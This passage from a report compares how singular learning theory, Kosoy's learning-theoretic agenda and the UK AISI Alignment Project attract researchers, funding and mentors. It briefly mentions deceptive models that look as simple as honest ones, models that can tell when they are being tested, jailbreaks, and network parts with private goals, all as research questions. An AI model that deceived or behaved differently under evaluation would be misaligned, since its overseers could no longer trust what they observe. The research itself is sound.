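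The experiments probably made recruitment easier. A newcomer can measure the LLC of a network without mastering the algebraic geometry behind it, and publish the result if it is interesting. By 2025 AISI could cite a series of papers on these tools, including one by Lau and colleagues on estimating the LLC and one by Baker and colleagues on susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a network respond to changes in the data.

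### A larger organisation in 2026

In 2026, people from Timaeus and AISI's alignment team announced a new non-profit, first called Sequent and later renamed Resolution, in *Sequent scale and automation*. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads the founding team, which includes Murfet, Hoogland and two others from Timaeus. The founders want to employ the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, whereas CORAL is known to have three researchers. They also want to raise an initial 100 to 150 million dollars, but did not say how much they had already secured.

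SLT will be one of several research areas at Resolution. The founders also hope to work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided), game theory, and agent foundations (the study of what an ideal agent should believe and do). Agent foundations includes much of what Kosoy does, so Resolution could employ people interested in her problems, or hire someone CORAL would have wanted.

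It will do little for beginners, because the founders plan to hire experienced researchers and have no current plans to develop people who still need substantial mentorship. They acknowledge that alignment organisations already struggle to find experienced researchers for founding teams, that their own hiring may make this worse, and that people early in their careers may lose opportunities. They hope other organisations will train the next generation. If Murfet and Hoogland have less time for scholars, SLT could face a shortage of mentors much like the LTA's.

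### Doubts about singular learning theory

SLT attracted this workforce before anyone had shown that it could make an AI system safe. One objection is that its main theorems describe an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible parameter settings, whereas engineers train networks by making many small adjustments to a single setting. In the earlier example, the Bayesian learner switches solutions at about 25,000 examples, but a real network might find the second solution much later or never.

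The usual answer is to test the LLC empirically. If it changes when a network acquires a new ability, it may be useful even though the theorem does not strictly apply. But the estimates rely on sampling methods, and proving that those methods converge is still on the list of possible projects for MATS scholars. In its 2025 call for proposals, AISI also treated it as an open question whether the LLC could predict sudden changes in a model's capabilities or honesty.

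Another objection is that simplicity is a different property from good behaviour. An honest model and a deceptive one could have the same LLC, so a researcher would have no reason to prefer either on that basis alone. The founders of Resolution largely accept this. They write in *Sequent scale and automation* that developers might learn from SLT when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. They hope to get that from scalable oversight. This division of work is sensible, but it makes SLT's usefulness depend on progress in another unfinished field.

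The same founders say that no non-profit working on alignment theory, including Timaeus, has yet changed how companies train their most advanced models. They do credit Murfet's programme with applications to networks with billions of parameters. To address this lack of influence, they propose doing more engineering and relying heavily on AI systems to automate research. They admit that every one of their research bets could fail.

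Recruits to both SLT and Kosoy's agenda have to accept that the benefits for alignment may come much later, so uncertainty about those benefits can't be the whole reason so few people joined hers. In the meantime, SLT recruits had work that machine learning researchers outside alignment could also recognise as progress.

### The first round of the Alignment Project

AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million (about $20 million) from governments, companies and charities. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had given to technical alignment and oversight the year before. The new fund considerably increased the money available.

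Researchers had six weeks to submit an initial proposal. AISI received more than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 applicants to prepare full applications and announced 60 awards in February 2026. At most 7.5 percent of the original applicants succeeded, but about 59 percent of those shortlisted did. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, shortlisted applicants worked with AISI while preparing their full applications.

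ALTER's prize had attracted one entry, and the amount of money was only part of the difference. AISI asked for a short proposal first and funded research not yet done, whereas ALTER paid only for finished results. An academic could apply to AISI in a few days without giving up other work.

Official sources describe the fund's total differently. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported that over £27 million was "available" for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's later overview of the fund, *The Alignment Project*, describes the same sum as "awarded" to over 60 projects. If 60 projects shared £27 million, the average grant was about £450,000, but it was lower if some of the money was for later awards. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

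The government had also expected a second round in the summer of 2026. By August, UK AISI thought a similar programme was unlikely to run that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It did not explain the change.

### Who received the money

It is unclear how many of the 60 grants count as learning theory. AISI lists it among the fields represented, but the term covers work ranging from theorems about ideal learners to experiments on how networks train. Five grants described by their funders or universities are at least close to learning theory. AISI gave details of one at Stanford, Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more, and *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) covers the Canadian projects.

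| Lead researchers | University | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Stanford | Training methods whose results follow a known probability distribution |
| Benjamin Van Roy | Stanford | A mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system |
| John Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | Stanford | The data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences |
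| Linglong Kong | Alberta | Whether further training can reliably correct bad behaviour |
| Yonatan Kahn | Toronto | Simulated physics data for testing theories of how networks learn and scale |

All of these researchers already had university posts. Duchi is an associate professor of statistics and electrical engineering, and Kahn's project draws on high-energy physics. The fund has therefore reached academic theory groups, which the LTA's recruitment schemes have not managed to do. But the researchers could propose work in their own fields, and some might have done similar work without the grant. They count as employed on alignment, at least part-time, while the money lasts. It will not be known until 2028 whether they meet the strictest standard for a recruit, which is to be still working on the subject two years later.

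The Canadian grants are worth 165,000 dollars each for one year, with a possible second year. That is about as short as the post Kosoy wanted to fund on Manifund, but Kong and Kahn do not lose their jobs if the grant ends. The ELLIS Institute (2026), which employs machine learning researchers in Tübingen, Germany, will use a larger grant to pay five people to study full-time for two years whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. That one grant, on a subject outside learning theory, supports more full-time researchers than the whole of CORAL.

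### Kosoy's problems in the British call

AISI's call also covered the LTA. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a version of the call for readers of the alignment forums, AISI said it had chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". *Research Areas in Learning Theory (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)* appeared under Edmund Lau's name. Lau had led the work on estimating the LLC. This part of the call includes several questions about SLT and several from Kosoy's work.

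In one question, AISI asked for an algorithm that copes with traps (irreversible mistakes) even when the true environment is not among the learner's hypotheses, and suggested password-guessing games as a test. If a door has a four-digit code and locks for good after three wrong guesses, an agent that knows nothing about the code has at most a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting in, whatever algorithm it uses. A useful theorem would have to specify what advance knowledge or help the agent needs.

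Other questions connected the agenda to existing neural networks. Kosoy's work on ambiguous online learning includes a measure of how difficult a class of hypotheses is to learn. AISI asked whether a version of this measure for deep networks could predict how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. It also asked whether infra-Bayesian methods could detect two parts of a network treating each other as agents with private goals. An applicant could test this on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Both questions would be easier for an engineer to start with than most of the projects on Kosoy's lists.

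The call put her problems in front of far more academics than ALTER's announcements had, and offered up to £1 million. None of the five grants in the table is for one of her problems. This is some evidence that a lack of publicity and money was not the only obstacle, but it is weak, because most of the 60 projects have no detailed public description and one may be CORAL's own. Her questions were also a few among dozens and took up a sentence or two each. An academic who had never heard of infra-Bayesianism would have had six weeks to learn enough to write a proposal about it.

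### Two-year posts in Toronto

Postdoctoral posts can also bring mathematicians into the field, and they fit an academic career better than a job at a small charity does. In January 2026 PrincInt, the organisation behind the PIBBSS fellowship, advertised two-year positions at the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto. The salary was 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars, or roughly 51,000 to 65,000 US dollars. Most of that range is below the lowest salary ALTER offered in 2022.

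The researchers would work on mathematics for AI interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The topics included methods from physics for describing very large networks, ways of tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, and the geometry of the landscapes that networks move through as they learn. The last is close to SLT, but none comes directly from the LTA. PrincInt promised mentors from its own network and from two Toronto research institutes, the Schwartz Reisman Institute and the Vector Institute.

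For a recent doctoral graduate, these posts carry less risk than a one-year job at CORAL, and a hiring committee will recognise the institute. PrincInt does not appear to have announced how many people applied or who got the posts, so it is too early to say whether posts with lower pay but an academic host attract more mathematicians.

### Five differences from the learning-theoretic agenda

| | LTA | SLT through Timaeus | Alignment Project |
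|---|---|---|---|
| Academic literature | Large for bandits and imprecise probability, but infra-Bayesianism began on forums | Watanabe's theory, which predates the alignment work | Usually the applicants' own fields |
| University host | None for recruits | Melbourne for Murfet until early 2025 | A university for each of the five projects above |
| Tests on real networks | None known | Yes, including large ones | Yes, in several projects |
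| Mentors | Mainly Kosoy | At least Murfet and Hoogland | Project leaders, with advice from AISI |
| Size and length of funding | About $400,000 a year, now secured until about the end of 2027 | $1,557,000 in January 2025, for an unstated period | £50,000 to £1 million a project, for two years in one case |

The existing academic literature helped SLT because newcomers could learn from it, and mathematicians could judge the theory's quality without relying on the opinion of people in alignment. The subject was still hard, since Watanabe's proofs need algebraic geometry, which few machine learning researchers know. Difficult mathematics alone therefore does not explain why the LTA stayed small.

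The value of a university host is harder to assess. Murfet's post gave him an income while Timaeus was new, and it may have made the programme more credible to other mathematicians. Yet Timaeus received its largest known grants and advertised several jobs around the time he left Melbourne. A host may matter most early in a programme, or to recruits who want to return to a university.

Experiments on real networks seem to have made more difference. They allowed Timaeus to recruit physicists and engineers as well as mathematicians, and its scholars could get results without first extending the theory. The LTA provides some evidence of the same effect. Paul Rapoport's SPAR project, which built an infra-Bayesian agent, drew more participants than Kosoy's own mentorship is known to have drawn. The theory was the same, but the work was programming. The mentor and scheme also differed, so the type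 of task may not be the only reason.

Having more than one mentor helped Timaeus run projects in parallel and made the programme less dependent on one person's time. The Alignment Project avoided this dependence almost entirely by choosing established researchers, who could supervise their own students and staff. Kosoy needs people who can supervise others on her agenda, but she has mostly had to train them herself.

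Money clearly allowed both efforts to grow, but their success may also have attracted the money. Open Philanthropy made its two grants more than a year after Timaeus started, when funders could already see its team and some of its work. A similar grant to ALTER in 2022 might have paid for several mathematicians, but ALTER would still have had to find them, and it struggled to find one.

These cases cannot show how much each difference contributed, because the efforts differ in all five respects at once. They also began at different times. Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesianism in 2020, when far fewer scientists were worried about AI than in 2025. Murfet's decision to leave a tenured post for alignment was unusual, and another mathematician with the same theory and funding might not have built the same group. The Alignment Project funded research by people who already had careers, which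 is easier than persuading someone to start a new one.

AISI may already have the data for a fairer comparison. Its call offered the same money, deadline and publicity for problems from SLT and from Kosoy's agenda. If AISI counted how many of the 800 proposals addressed each, it could see which attracted more academics when funding was equal. A large gap would suggest that the difference came from the subjects themselves, or from how well applicants already knew them. AISI is not known to have published such a count.
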